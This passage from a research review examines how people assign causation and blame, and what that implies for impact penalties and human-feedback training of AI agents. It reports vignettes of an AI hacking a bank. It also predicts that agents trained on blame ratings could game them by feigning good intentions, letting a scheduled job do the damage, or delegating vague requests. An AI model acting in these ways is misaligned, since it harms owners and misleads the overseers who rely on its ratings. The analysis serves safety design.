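The fraction matched participants' judgments worst when every member of a four-player team failed. If the team needed all four to succeed, three others would have had to succeed before any one player was pivotal, so the fraction is 1/4. If one success would have been enough, each player was pivotal and the fraction is 1. But participants held a player more responsible in the team that needed all four, where more had depended on each player beforehand.

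That result bears on the folder, which survives only if every agent leaves it alone. If four agents delete it, each is fully critical but has a degree of responsibility of only 1/4. If four agents instead ignore a scheduled job that any of them could have cancelled, each is pivotal and so has a degree of responsibility of 1, but its criticality is only 1/4. If people judge agents as they judge players, they will hold the deleters more responsible than the bystanders, which is the opposite of the ranking that 1/(N + 1) gives. The inaction penalty is 0 for all eight agents.

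The game doesn't show how much more, because its players were trying to succeed and none of them chose to do damage. The experiment is also weaker evidence for the exact fraction than the correlation of 0.90 suggests, since a plain but-for test gave 0.89. The two measures agreed closely across these particular teams. The best evidence for partial responsibility comes from four results in a single kind of team, where criticality stayed the same. The average rating was 48 when N was 2, 58 when it was 1, and 82 or 90 when it was 0. A but-for test would give players with an N of 1 or 2 no responsibility.

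### Committee votes

In *Predicting responsibility judgments from dispositional inferences and causal attributions*, Langenhoff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2021) tested the voting examples that originally motivated the fraction. They described small political committees and varied how many votes a policy needed, which party supported it and how each member voted. In the first experiment, 40 people rated how important a member's vote was. The fraction correlated with their ratings at 0.88. Adding the number of members who had voted the same way raised the correlation to 0.92.

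The number of votes mattered even when the fraction didn't change. Every supporter was pivotal both when a policy needed one vote and got exactly one, and when it needed five and got all five. Participants still rated the single vote about 22 points more important.

In the second experiment, 208 people rated responsibility across 170 committees. A model using the fraction, the number of similar votes and how surprising the vote was correlated with the ratings at 0.77. We can use its estimates to compare a member whose vote alone passed a policy with one of two members whose votes were each enough. With surprise held constant, the second member's rating is about 7 points lower because that member is not pivotal, and another 6 points lower because there are two causes. Ignoring surprise, the rating drops from 68 to 55. The fraction would halve responsibility, and an inaction penalty would remove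 it.

Most of those policies had no stated content. The third experiment compared a harmless proposal to change the font of government documents with one to bring back corporal punishment in schools. For the font change, going from a vote that wasn't pivotal at all to a pivotal one raised responsibility ratings by an estimated 38 points. For corporal punishment, it raised them by only 9, with a 95% interval from −6 to 23. A third group rated how morally wrong it was to vote for corporal punishment. Their ratings averaged 89 and didn't depend on whether the vote was pivotal.

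The fourth experiment suggests that the fraction matters no less when an outcome is bad, so the previous result may not limit its use for harm. In this experiment, 50 people judged policies ranging from harmless to very bad. Every policy needed two votes and got between two and five. Importance ratings followed the curve of 1/(N + 1) better than a straight line, with fitted values of 88 for two votes, 55 for three and 39 for five. Importance predicted responsibility about as well for bad policies as for neutral ones, though participants answered both questions on the same screen, which may have encouraged consistent answers. Wrongness ratings were again almost unrelated to how close the vote was to being pivotal.

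So the answer in case 4 depends on whether people are asked about responsibility or wrongness. They would probably hold one agent somewhat less responsible because of the other, but they might not think deleting the folder was any less wrong.

### Causes that would have worked anyway

The formula 1/(N + 1) gives every pivotal agent the maximum score of 1, but people still distinguish between them, partly by how much luck was involved. *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation* (Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues, 2020) calls a cause robust if it would still have produced its effect under many different background conditions.

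In the paper's first experiment, 102 people watched a player throw a dart that determined whether a computer would roll one, two or three dice. The player won if the total was at least six. One die wins only on a six, whereas three dice win on 206 of the 216 possible rolls. Participants held the player more responsible for winning when more dice were rolled, even when the total was exactly six in every case. For a given number of dice, the dart's distance from the centre made no difference to their judgments.

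More dice also make a win more likely, so the next experiment separated robustness from probability. Footballers took free kicks either around a wall of moving defenders or straight at it, hoping for a gap. Participants learned that both kinds of player scored equally often. Neither kind of goal would have happened without the kick, so the fraction is 1 for both. Yet people gave more credit for kicks around the wall, whose success didn't depend on where the defenders were. The effect was clear among 22 people who saw each player's earlier attempts. Among people who only read the scoring rates, it fell short of statistical significance in a group of 20 and was small but significant in another group of 46.

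Curving a ball around a wall also takes more skill. A later experiment avoided this by describing job candidates who revised both possible exam topics or only one. Revising both gave a 50% chance of passing whichever topic came up, while revising one gave a 70% chance on that topic and 30% on the other. Responsibility ratings were again higher for the robust choice, revising both. A follow-up asked about responsibility and causal strength, and robustness raised ratings of responsibility but not of causal strength.

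In case 4, each agent's deletion is robust because it destroys the folder whatever the other agent does. If the server needs two confirmations, each agent's command works only if the other confirms too. Robustness should therefore make people hold an agent more responsible when either deletion is enough, while the fraction gives it less responsibility. Experiments with a single dart player or footballer can't show which effect is stronger.

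### Agents that act more than once

The team games and votes give each person one choice. Agents on a server act repeatedly, respond to one another and see only part of what is happening. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, extend the fraction to this setting. They start from a version that gives an agent

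m/k

Here k is the number of actions that must differ for the outcome to change, counting the actions in the cause and any others considered along with it, and m is the number of actions in the cause that the agent took. Each agent in case 4 took one of the two actions in the cause, so each gets 1/2, as before.

Triantafyllou and colleagues found that an agent could reduce this fraction by being more persistent. In their example, an assassin has two chances to poison a glass of water. He poisons it at the first, and would have done so at the second if he hadn't already. Preventing the death would require stopping him at the first chance and keeping him from acting at the second, so k is 2 and his responsibility is 1/2. An assassin who would have tried only once has a responsibility of 1. To stop persistence from lowering responsibility, they leave the agent's own backup actions out of k,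 which gives both assassins a responsibility of 1.

A software agent that retries failed commands resembles the persistent assassin. The usual inaction rollout avoids the problem because it assumes that the agent does nothing after the current step. But Lindner and colleagues suggested using the agent's actual plan instead. If both rollouts include a plan to delete the folder at the next step, deleting it now brings almost no penalty, because the agent would have deleted it anyway.

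Triantafyllou and colleagues also average over all the sets of actions that could have changed the result, instead of using only the one that gives the agent the largest fraction. They tested their methods on a card game in which two programmed agents played as a team. One five-round draw had 19 explanations, each a minimal set of changes that would have let the team win. Changing how these explanations were weighted moved most of the responsibility from one agent to the other. The researchers didn't ask people which weighting seemed fair, so the experiment doesn't show which one matches human judgment.

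The calculations assumed full knowledge of each agent's policy and every chance event. A designer can record the policies and random numbers of her own agents, but usually not those of other people's agents. The calculations also used an exhaustive search, and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) uses the same framework and tries to reduce the computation.

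### Many copies of one agent

Running many copies of the same program can easily produce overdetermination. Suppose ten copies on a server all need disk space, and each can predict what the others will do. If deleting the folder is worthwhile for one copy, it is probably worthwhile for the rest. Each copy therefore predicts that the folder will be deleted anyway, calculates a penalty of 0, and deletes it for any positive reward. A copy running alone with λ at 0.67 would delete it only for a reward above 0.67.

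The copies could equally well expect one another to leave the folder alone. Each would then face the full penalty and would leave the folder alone if the reward for deleting it were small enough. Both expectations are self-fulfilling, so the penalty doesn't determine which outcome will occur. Uncertainty about the other copies helps only a little. If each copy thinks that each of the other nine has an independent 50% chance of deleting the folder, its expected penalty is about 0.002, while its degree of blame would be about 0.2.

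The penalties can also all be 0 when no copy could do the damage alone. Suppose a database fails if at least five agents flood it with requests, and ten do. It would still have failed if any one of them had refrained, so each agent's penalty is 0. Each agent would have been pivotal if five of the others had refrained, so its degree of responsibility is 1/6.

A designer could instead score the group by comparing the actual state with the one that would have followed if all ten copies had done nothing. The folder would have survived in that case, so the group's penalty is 1. If the server needed confirmations from both agents in a pair, the pair's penalty is also 1, not 2. This corrects the total in both cases, and it works well if the designer trains the copies as a single agent, because any change in the shared program changes what all ten do.

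With separately trained agents, the designer also has to decide how much to penalize each one. If every agent receives the full penalty whatever it did, an agent that expects the others to delete the folder has no reason to refrain. Dividing the penalty among the agents that deleted the folder gives it only a weak reason. With ten agents and λ at 0.67, each agent's share is 0.067. The Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a total among the members of a group, gives the same equal shares here.

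Penalizing each deleter for the full loss would keep each agent's penalty the same whether one agent or ten deleted. The penalties for ten agents would total ten times the loss, which seems excessive as a measure of damage, but people's ratings don't add up to a fixed total either. Lagnado and colleagues point out that courts don't shorten a murderer's sentence just because others took part.

A group penalty can also bring back clinginess. An agent penalized for what the other agents do has a reason to lock the folder or shut them down. That might be welcome when the others are about to destroy something valuable, but not when the owner has asked one of them to delete it.

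Finally, someone must decide which agents belong to the group. This is easy for ten copies that one company runs for one customer, but harder when two companies' agents delete the same folder, because neither designer can train the other's agent, and each can correctly calculate that the other's agent would have deleted the folder anyway.

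## Norms, intentions and whether the agent is an AI

Suppose that in case 4 of the folder example, the owner had allowed one of the two agents to delete files but not the other. Both send the same command at the same moment, so the inaction penalty and the fraction 1/(N + 1) each give both agents the same score. People would probably give them different causal ratings, because these ratings depend on whether an agent broke a rule, sometimes even when the rule has nothing to do with the harm. The ratings also depend on why the agent acted, whether someone told it to, and whether it is a person or a machine.

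### How rules change causal ratings

*Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) discusses a well-known story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens, but professors are supposed to buy their own. One morning an assistant and a professor each take one, and later the receptionist has no pen to write down an important message. The but-for test gives the same result for both, but people tend to say that the professor caused the problem. They are less likely to say this if the department lets professors take pens too.

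In this research, a norm can be a rule about what people ought to do or a regularity in what usually happens. A forest fire needs oxygen as much as it needs a match, but we normally call only the match a cause, because oxygen is always in the air. In one version of the pen story, professors always took pens despite the rule, and assistants never did although they were allowed to. People still tended to pick the professor as the cause, so the rule affected their judgments more than the habit did.

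Icard and colleagues explain these results by how people imagine alternatives. They propose that normal events come to mind more readily than abnormal ones. If a cause was abnormal, people mostly imagine it not happening and ask whether the outcome would have disappeared. If it was normal, they mostly imagine it happening and ask whether the outcome would have followed even in slightly different circumstances. The strength of the cause is then

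(1 − p) · necessity + p · sufficiency

Here p is how normal the cause seems, from 0 to 1, and q is how normal the other agent's act seems, on the same scale. Necessity is 1 if the outcome would not have happened without the cause, with other events as they actually were, and 0 otherwise. Sufficiency is the probability that the cause would still produce the outcome if the other events could vary. If the server needs both commands, necessity is 1 and sufficiency is q, so the strength is 1 − p + pq. If either command is enough, necessity is 0 and sufficiency is 1, so the strength is p.

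The table applies this to the two agents, using illustrative normality values of 0.8 for a permitted deletion and 0.2 for a forbidden one.

| | Server needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Inaction penalty, each agent | 1 | 0 |
| Causal strength, each agent, both permitted | 0.84 | 0.8 |
| Causal strength, forbidden agent | 0.96 | 0.2 |
| Causal strength, permitted agent acting with a forbidden one | 0.36 | 0.8 |

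So breaking a rule should make an agent more of a cause when the outcome needs both acts, but less of one when either act is enough. None of the earlier measures of causal strength that Icard and colleagues examined predicts the decrease, so they tested for it with stories about two people, Suzy and Billy. In one story, their actions delete information from a network. Suzy always follows the rules, while Billy follows them in some versions and breaks them in others. A second experiment used events that were common or rare instead of permitted or forbidden. The table shows average agreement, on a scale from 1 to 7, that the act or event caused the outcome. The averages are based on 426 people in the first experiment and 370 in the second.

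| Act or event | Outcome needs both | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Billy follows the rule | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Billy breaks the rule | 5.61 | 3.25 |
| Common event | 4.58 | 4.67 |
| Rare event | 5.58 | 3.89 |

Both predictions held in both experiments. The first row also counts against the but-for test. When Billy followed the rule, people agreed more strongly that he caused the outcome if either act was enough, even though the outcome would then have happened without him.

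How much people see someone as a cause can also depend on whether another person broke a rule. In an experiment by Kominsky and colleagues that Icard and colleagues review, Suzy and Billy enter a room and set off a motion detector. If the detector needs two people, participants rate Suzy as less of a cause when Billy was not allowed in the room. If one person is enough, Billy's permission makes no difference to her rating. An impact penalty on a permitted agent can't change in this way, because its calculation doesn't include what the other agent was allowed to do.

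The formula is only approximate. In *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, participants judged a game in which Joe wins a dollar if he draws a green ball from one box and a blue ball from another. As the formula predicts, the green ball's causal rating rose as green balls became rarer and fell as blue balls became rarer. But when Joe was certain to draw green, the rarity of blue balls no longer affected the rating. The formula predicts that it still would, because the strength equals q when p is 1.

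*Plural Causes* (Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes a rival formula that also assumes people imagine normal alternatives more often, but measures how strongly the cause and the outcome correlate across those alternatives. The paper's own experiments suggest that people can judge two events together as a single cause, and that these judgments aren't just a combination of their judgments of each event. This gives some psychological support to the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, which counts the two deletions in case 4 as a cause only when they are taken together.

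Imagined alternatives may also explain why people distinguish between two acts that were both necessary for an outcome. *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* gives the example of Mike, who knocks over a bottle, and Peter, who stops Jack from catching it. Both acts were needed for the spill, but most people think Mike caused it more than Peter did.

### A rule about answering the phone

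The rule doesn't have to concern the harm. In *The good, the bad, and the timely*, Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014) told participants about Alice and Zoe, who work in different rooms and sometimes log in to their company's central computer. Nobody knows that the computer does something unexpected whenever two people are logged in at once. In the simplest version, it sends an empty email to an address that doesn't exist. Each of the 1,283 participants read one version and said who caused the event.

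When Alice and Zoe logged in at the same moment, 82% of respondents answered "both". When one logged in half an hour after the other, only about 40% answered "both", and 44% named whoever logged in second. The but-for test treats the two logins the same, because the email depended on both.

Reuter and colleagues then added a company rule that only Alice could log in during the morning and only Zoe in the afternoon, so that someone would always be free to answer the phone. Zoe broke the rule by logging in at 9 a.m., at the same time as Alice. In this version, 80% named Zoe as the only cause, and 63% did so even when Alice logged in after her. If people judge software agents similarly, an agent running outside its permitted hours could be judged the main cause of a loss that depended equally on a second agent.

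In some versions the outcome was worse because the two logins deleted work emails containing important customer information. When the logins were simultaneous and nobody broke a rule, the share of people answering "both" fell from 82% to 49%, and the share answering "none of the two" rose from 11% to 43%. When the logins deleted dangerous spam instead, the answers barely changed. Many people therefore would not name anyone as the cause of a harm that nobody intended or could have foreseen.

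This is closer to a typical side effect than the gridworld clips in which blue always meant to help or hinder. The emails would have survived if either person had not logged in, so an inaction baseline with an accurate model of the computer would penalize each of them fully. Reuter and colleagues tentatively suggest that people don't want to hold someone responsible for bad luck, and that this reluctance affects their answers about causes. They didn't ask about responsibility, so the explanation is untested.

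### Does the wish to blame distort causal judgment?

The psychologist Mark Alicke thinks that people often decide whom to blame first and then adjust their causal judgments to fit. In *Culpable Causation* (1992), he told 174 students about John, who is driving at about 40 miles per hour in a 30 mph zone when he hits another car and injures its driver. In some versions John is hurrying home to hide an anniversary present from his parents, and in the others he is hurrying to hide a vial of cocaine from them. Each version also mentioned another possible cause, such as oil on the road or a branch covering a stop sign.

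John's motive doesn't affect his speed or the injuries, but 79% of students named him as the primary cause when he was hiding cocaine, compared with 49% when he was hiding the present. The motive had a smaller effect when students rated him on a scale from 0 to 10, averaging 6.5 for the cocaine and 5.7 for the present. Having to pick one primary cause may have exaggerated a modest difference.

Alicke later developed this idea into the culpable control model. According to *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame* (Alicke, 2000), people spontaneously evaluate what happened as good or bad, and a bad evaluation encourages them to review the evidence in a way that favours blame. *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) adds that this tendency can overwhelm people's inclination to make allowances or forgive. On this theory, when people rate how much someone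 caused an outcome, they are partly rating how much they blame that person.

Icard and colleagues reply that a wish to blame can't easily explain why breaking a rule sometimes *lowers* a causal rating. If people wanted to blame Billy for breaking the rule, they should rate him as more of a cause whether or not the outcome also needed Suzy. The deleted customer emails are also a problem for Alicke. If he is right, a bad outcome should make people want to blame somebody. But the deletion made people less willing to name a cause, and a separate group blamed Alice and Zoe no more for it than for the empty email.

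The theory that norms guide imagination doesn't explain why the badness of the outcome mattered when nobody had broken a rule. It also needs an extra assumption to explain the case of John, who was speeding in both versions. Perhaps people more readily imagine him not hurrying when his errand was illegitimate. Icard and colleagues accept that several processes may be at work. In their one story with a good outcome, breaking a rule raised Billy's causal rating less than in the others, which they thought might reflect reluctance to credit a wrongdoer. Norms probably guide which alternatives people imagine, and a wish to blame probably also affects some ratings.

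The dispute affects how we should interpret a mismatch between ratings and a formula. If Alicke is right about a case, the rating contains an error that the formula avoids, but if people are comparing what happened with what should have happened, the formula leaves out part of what they mean by a cause.

### Giving an order and carrying it out

Alice and Zoe acted independently, but one agent often acts because another told it to. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues studied this with stories based on criminal cases in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain* (2026). In the first study, 90 people read that Adam tells Ben to attack Veronica, who dies of her injuries. Ben got 58% of the two men's combined score for causing her death, and Adam got 42%. Blame was split more evenly, with 54% for Ben and 46% for Adam.

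The next two studies varied how directly the men caused the harm and what they intended. In one story, Veronica survives the attack with a damaged leg, which later causes a fatal fall. Across such stories, adding a step between the men's actions and the harm slightly reduced both men's causal and punishment ratings but had no clear effect on blame. Adam got lower ratings than Ben when he had only wanted Ben to "rough up" Veronica, but their ratings didn't differ significantly when he had ordered the killing.

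The 384 participants in the fourth study also estimated how likely the death would have been without each man. Their estimates averaged 15% without Adam and 23% without Ben, so they considered Adam more necessary. Yet they rated Ben as more of a cause and more blameworthy, the reverse of what a graded but-for test would predict.

Participants thought there was a 69% chance that Adam would have found someone else if Ben had refused. Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that people who are easy to replace would get less blame, but Cheung and colleagues found no reliable reduction in blame for Ben. The more replaceable Ben seemed, the more people blamed Adam. This analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that being replaceable does little to reduce a person's blame for a deliberate attack.

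Cheung and colleagues suggest that Ben's rating was higher because he used physical force and because small changes in his actions would have changed Veronica's injuries. The second reason reflects the distinction between affecting whether something happens and affecting how it happens. The researchers also say that participants may have thought Ben had the last chance to prevent the harm. Criminal law in the United States and Britain doesn't treat someone as more culpable just for carrying out a killing, and often treats the person who ordered it as more culpable.

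### The AI that hacked a bank

Carro and Lagnado's bank story has the same structure, except that the AI carries out the attack. In their first study, the user asked only for money. Participants blamed the AI more than the user (78 to 45) and thought it was better able to foresee the losses (68 to 38). Of their explanations, 26% mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% mentioned autonomy and 18% mentioned a broken norm.

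The second study varied who made the decisions, with about 54 people reading each version. In the first version, the user tells the AI to get money by hacking the bank. In the second, he asks for money and the AI decides to hack. In the third, he tells the AI that he wants funds for a political campaign, and the AI decides to gain influence by acquiring money. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance, from 0 to 100, that the losses would have happened without each party.

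| Who decided | Cause (AI / user) | Blame (AI / user) | Chance of loss without (AI / user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| User chose goal and means | 62 / 82 | 47 / 87 | 22 / 24 |
| User chose goal, AI chose means | 80 / 51 | 74 / 50 | 19 / 41 |
| AI chose goal and means | 78 / 48 | 73 / 49 | 29 / 48 |

An inaction penalty on the AI would be the same in all three versions, because the AI carries out the hack each time. But its blame rating was 26 points higher when it had chosen the means itself.

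Carro and Lagnado think people saw the AI in the first version as having little autonomy, more like a tool in the user's hands. This would explain why the user got higher ratings than the AI, while Adam didn't get higher ratings than Ben when he gave Ben orders. But autonomy can't be the whole explanation, because the AI's ratings didn't rise further when it chose the goal as well. Participants also gave the user a blame rating of 49 in the third version, although he hadn't asked the AI to do anything.

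### The same act by a person and by a machine

The third study swapped the roles. An AI tells a man either to hack the bank or to make money, and in both cases he hacks the bank. The table combines these results with the second study's to compare a human and an AI in the same role.

| Role | Human (cause / blame) | AI (cause / blame) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered the hacking | 82 / 87 | 56 / 57 |
| Hacked the bank as ordered | 84 / 87 | 62 / 47 |
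| Asked only for money | 51 / 50 | 27 / 26 |
| Chose to hack when asked for money | 93 / 94 | 80 / 74 |

The AI got lower ratings than the human in every role, by 13 to 26 points for cause and 20 to 40 for blame. Estimates of how likely the losses were without the agent did not differ significantly between the human and the AI in any of the four roles. People therefore rated the human and the AI differently even though they thought the outcome depended on each to a similar extent.

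We can't attribute all of the difference to whether the agent was an AI or a human, because swapping the roles also changed who the agent was talking to. People may judge a man who obeys a chatbot harshly because he could easily have ignored it. The swapped stories were also stranger, since the AI wanted money for its own political campaign.

### The developer and the parts of the system

A fourth study, with about 80 people per version, added the company that developed the AI. In the version where the user orders the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but released it anyway to outpace competitors. In the version where the AI chooses to hack, the developer had not tested it properly, and the user left it unsupervised while he went grocery shopping.

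| Party | User ordered the hacking (cause / blame) | AI chose to hack (cause / blame) |
|---|---|---|
| User | 86 / 88 | 38 / 36 |
| AI | 54 / 49 | 73 / 68 |
| Developer | 78 / 78 | 82 / 82 |

Participants blamed the developer about as much for failing to test the system as for ignoring a test result. These ratings showed little sign of omission bias, perhaps because the developer had a clear duty to test. When the AI chose to hack, adding the developer to the story lowered the user's blame rating from 50 to 36, although the user had now also left the AI alone. The AI's ratings did not change significantly.

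The version in which the user ordered the hacking is one of the clearest mismatches with the but-for test. Participants put the chance of the losses at 59 without the user and 24 without the AI, but blamed the user far more than the AI. In the second study, which had no developer, the figure without the user was only 24. Presumably people in the first study thought that if a company released such a dangerous system, somebody else would have misused it. The user's blame rating was almost the same in both studies, at 87 and 88, so participants didn't blame him less for being replaceable either.

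The fifth study split the AI into a language model, which planned the attack, and an agentic tool, which carried it out. When the user ordered the hacking, his ratings were 89 for cause and 93 for blame, and both parts of the AI got around 50. When the AI chose to hack, the tool got slightly higher ratings than the language model (78 to 69 for cause, and 79 to 70 for blame). This matches the result for Adam and Ben, in which the one who carried out the act got higher ratings.

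Splitting the AI had a larger effect on the user's causal rating. When he asked only for money, his rating was 25, about half of what it was for the same request to a single system. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility over the additional parts. They also report that the split lowered the AI's causal rating from 80 to 69, but 69 is the rating of the language model alone. The tool was rated 78, almost as high as the undivided system.

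All five studies describe the same crime, and the participants came only from Britain and the United States. The user's causal rating for the same vague request ranged from 25 to 51 across the studies, depending on the rest of the story. The exact ratings from one vignette are therefore unlikely to carry over to another kind of harm, such as a deleted folder.

### Do people blame machines more than people?

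Results from other experiments are mixed on whether people hold AI more responsible than humans. In their review, Carro and Lagnado cite two studies of self-driving vehicles, by Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) and Mei and colleagues (2025), in which people blamed the systems more than the humans. Brailsford and colleagues (2025) also found that people attributed more responsibility to AI in everyday collaboration. But Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that a robot got less blame than a human or a company for the same farming decision, and Qiao and colleagues (2025) found similar ratings for humans and AI in healthcare.

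Some of the disagreement probably comes from comparing blame for an AI with blame for different people, either the human working with it or a human who did the same thing. In the bank studies, when the AI chose to hack, people blamed it more than they blamed the user, but less than they blamed a man who made the same choice.

Malle and colleagues (2015) compared a robot with a human facing the same moral dilemma, and people blamed the robot more than the human for declining to sacrifice one person for the good of many. People may therefore apply different norms to machines, expecting a machine to calculate in situations where they would forgive a person for hesitating. Joo (2024) found that people who attribute more of a mind to an AI blame it more and hold the human involved less accountable. So the blame an agent gets for deleting a folder could change as people's beliefs about AI change,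 even if the command it ran and the owner's loss stay the same.

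## What human feedback would teach an agent about its impact

Instead of using a formula, designers can have people rate what an agent did and train it to get higher ratings, much as AI companies already train language models on people's judgments of their answers. The agent will then learn whatever the ratings measure, which depends heavily on the question people answer.

### From ratings to rewards

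People can't rate every action an agent takes during training, so they rate a sample of records, each listing the commands an agent ran and what happened next. The designer then fits a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a new record, and trains the agent on its predictions.

If a reward model is trained to minimize squared error, its predictions approach the average rating. Suppose two-thirds of raters rate an agent's blame at 40 because it only stood by, and the rest rate it at 80 because they see no difference between acts and omissions. The model will predict about 53, a rating that none of them gave.

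Many designers instead ask which of two records is better. The usual model for such comparisons is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards for the two records, and the designer chooses them to fit people's answers. If half of raters prefer A, the rewards are equal. If 73% do, r(A) is higher by 1, and if 99% do, by about 4.6. A comparison therefore measures how many people prefer a record, not how strongly they prefer it. Suppose 99% of raters prefer a record without losses to one in which the agent deletes a scratch file, and 99% also prefer it to one in which the agent deletes the only copy of a folder. The two records with deletions get the same reward, unless raters also compare them with each other.

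This could magnify omission bias. In the original tennis experiment, 65% of students thought John's omissions were less bad than his acts, and most of the rest saw no difference. If people who see no difference choose at random, about 81% will pick the omission in a comparison. That gives the omission a reward advantage of about 1.5, a third of the 4.6 difference between a loss and no loss. In the replication by Jamison and colleagues, however, people rated silence only somewhat less immoral than acting. The experiments differ in other ways, but a mild preference that many people share can become a large difference in reward.

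### Four questions about one event

A designer could put any of these questions to the raters:

1. How much did the agent change?
2. How far did the agent cause the loss?
3. How much is the agent to blame?
4. How bad is the result?

In case 2 of the folder example, the agent ignores the scheduled job. Suppose another agent deletes a folder because its owner asked it to. Raters asked how much each agent changed should give the first almost nothing and the second a high score, and they should reverse those scores when asked about blame. They would probably give both agents substantial ratings as causes, since people in the motorboat experiment accepted inactions as causes almost as readily as actions. Only the first agent's behavior leads to a bad result, because the other owner wanted her folder gone. An agent trained on answers about change would therefore learn to resist an ordinary request,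 whereas one trained on answers about blame would carry it out.

People don't fully separate questions about causes from questions about rules. A rule about answering the phone affected whom they named as the cause of a computer error, so a designer who asks about causes will also collect opinions about rules.

An agent in training learns from differences between the scores its options receive. Asking raters only about the result avoids disputes about cause and guilt, but it can remove those differences. In case 4, the folder disappears whether or not the first agent sends its command. Raters who judge only the result will give both options the same score, so the agent has no reason to refrain. It has the same incentive as under a but-for test, even though nobody asked the raters about causation. To discourage the deletion, raters have to judge what the agent did.

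### The five cases side by side

The table assumes the folder is worth 1 to its owner, opening it is the only auxiliary goal, and the penalty adds up the differences between rollouts with a discount factor γ of 0.99. Counterfactual harm is the simple version, which depends only on whether the owner ends up with the folder. The last column is a prediction from the experiments on people. It assumes the agent could foresee the loss and the owner didn't want it.

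| Case | Stepwise attainable-utility penalty | Counterfactual harm, inaction default | Actual-cause harm, folder owed | Direction of human blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent deletes the folder | 1 | 1 | 1 | High, but lower for an honest mistake |
| 2. The agent ignores the scheduled job | 0 | 0 | 1 | Usually below case 1; higher if its task was to protect files |
| 3. The agent deletes the folder n steps early | 1 − γⁿ (0.01 for 1 step, 0.45 for 60) | 0 | 1 | High, perhaps somewhat below case 1 |
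| 4. Two agents delete it at once (each agent's score) | 0 | 0 | 1 for the pair; each is part of a cause | Somewhat below case 1, well above zero |
| 5. The agent cancels the job | γⁿ (0.99 for 1 step, 0.55 for 60) | 0 | 0 | None; probably praise |

All four columns agree only about case 1.

### What each signal would reward

The following predictions are inferences from these scores and from experiments on people, not results from agents trained on such ratings.

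Suppose the job will delete the folder at the next step, and the agent can ignore the job, delete the folder now or cancel the job. The attainable utility penalty is almost zero for deleting the folder now, since the job would have deleted it anyway, but higher for cancelling the job, which saves the folder.

Counterfactual harm is 0 for all three options, so if the designer subtracts it from the task reward, the agent will choose whichever option is most convenient. It has a reason to save the folder only if its objective also includes the owner's welfare.

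Actual-cause harm is 1 for ignoring the job, 1 for deleting the folder and 0 for cancelling, so with λ at 0.67 the agent will cancel if doing so reduces its reward by less than 0.67. If cancelling would reduce its reward by more than that, the agent may as well delete the folder itself and take the disk space immediately, because the measure treats neglect and destruction as equally harmful and the penalty is the same as for waiting for the job.

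Blame ratings avoid this problem. People would probably blame the agent most for deleting the folder, less for ignoring the job and not at all for cancelling it. Of the four signals in the table, only blame ranks all three options as the owner would.

But blame has weaknesses too, and the first is that it can understate neglect. An agent that wants the folder gone can reduce its blame by waiting for the job to delete it, especially if the agent seems indifferent. Raters may also miss the omission, because the record of an agent that ignores the job contains no command involving the folder and looks like ordinary work. Unless the designer adds the job to the record, many raters will not blame the agent at all.

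Agents can also benefit from looking well-intentioned. By extrapolation, the gridworld equations of Wu and colleagues give a blue figure that makes red fail a much lower responsibility rating if blue clearly meant to help. A language model can create that impression by writing that it is freeing space to protect the owner's other files, and then deleting the folder. Training on blame would favour whatever makes raters infer good intentions, and there are easier ways to do that than having good intentions.

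An agent can also avoid blame by delegating. In Carro and Lagnado's bank stories, people blamed an AI less than half as much for asking a man for money as for ordering him to hack a bank, although he hacked the bank in both cases. An agent trained on such ratings has a reason to give other agents vague requests and not to ask how they will carry them out.

### When to follow the formula and when to follow people

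A designer can reasonably use the formula to set a penalty before an agent acts and rely on people to judge the act afterward, because the penalty and the judgment have different purposes.

Efforts to prevent early deletion should follow the judgment of people, who don't excuse an agent just because something else would have deleted the folder later. The agent's forecast of that later deletion may be wrong, and if it urgently needs the space, it can ask. After a deletion, people are also right that the agent destroyed the folder, but 1 − γⁿ is a better starting point for compensation because it reflects how much use of the folder the owner lost.

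People are right about rescue both before and after the act, with one exception. Turner and colleagues penalized gains in ability so that an agent would not disable its off-switch, which is still a good reason. A designer could keep the penalty for gains that concern the off-switch or the agent's own permissions, and otherwise penalize only losses. This requires a short list of exceptions, although impact measures were supposed to make such lists unnecessary.

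Neither the formulas nor people's ratings are adequate for cases of neglect. To prevent neglect, the designer should decide what the agent's duties are, such as warning the owner, and penalize the agent for breaking them. Judgments made afterwards should also depend on those duties.

A different baseline could capture part of this. Lindner and colleagues note that Armstrong and Levinstein, in an early proposal for impact measures, compared the world with one in which nobody had ever deployed the agent. This is close to what participants imagine when researchers ask what would have happened without blue. If the owner had never deployed an agent to guard her files, she might have made a backup or asked a colleague to check the scheduled jobs. The folder would then have survived without the agent, so the agent's neglect gets a positive score. An agent that only clears logs would still score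 zero, because the owner wouldn't have arranged anything different. But this baseline requires the designer to predict what people would have done over months, which is harder than predicting what a server would do at the next step.

When several agents delete a folder, even penalties based on people's ratings are too lenient to prevent the deletion. Each agent should expect a penalty for the whole loss, or the designer should train the agents as a group. Once the folder has been deleted, it is reasonable to hold each agent somewhat less responsible than if it had acted alone.

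When the aim is prevention, an impact measure should ignore the agent's intentions, as the formula does, because the folder is just as lost if the agent meant well. It should also ignore people's tendency to blame an AI less than a human for the same act. After the loss, intentions matter even to a designer who doesn't want to punish software, because they affect how to fix the agent. An agent that mistook the folder for scratch data may need better information, but better information would probably help an agent that wanted to destroy the folder do so more effectively.

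### Learning from people what not to disturb

A designer can also ask people what matters and leave the rest to a planning program. Lindner and colleagues describe several such methods.

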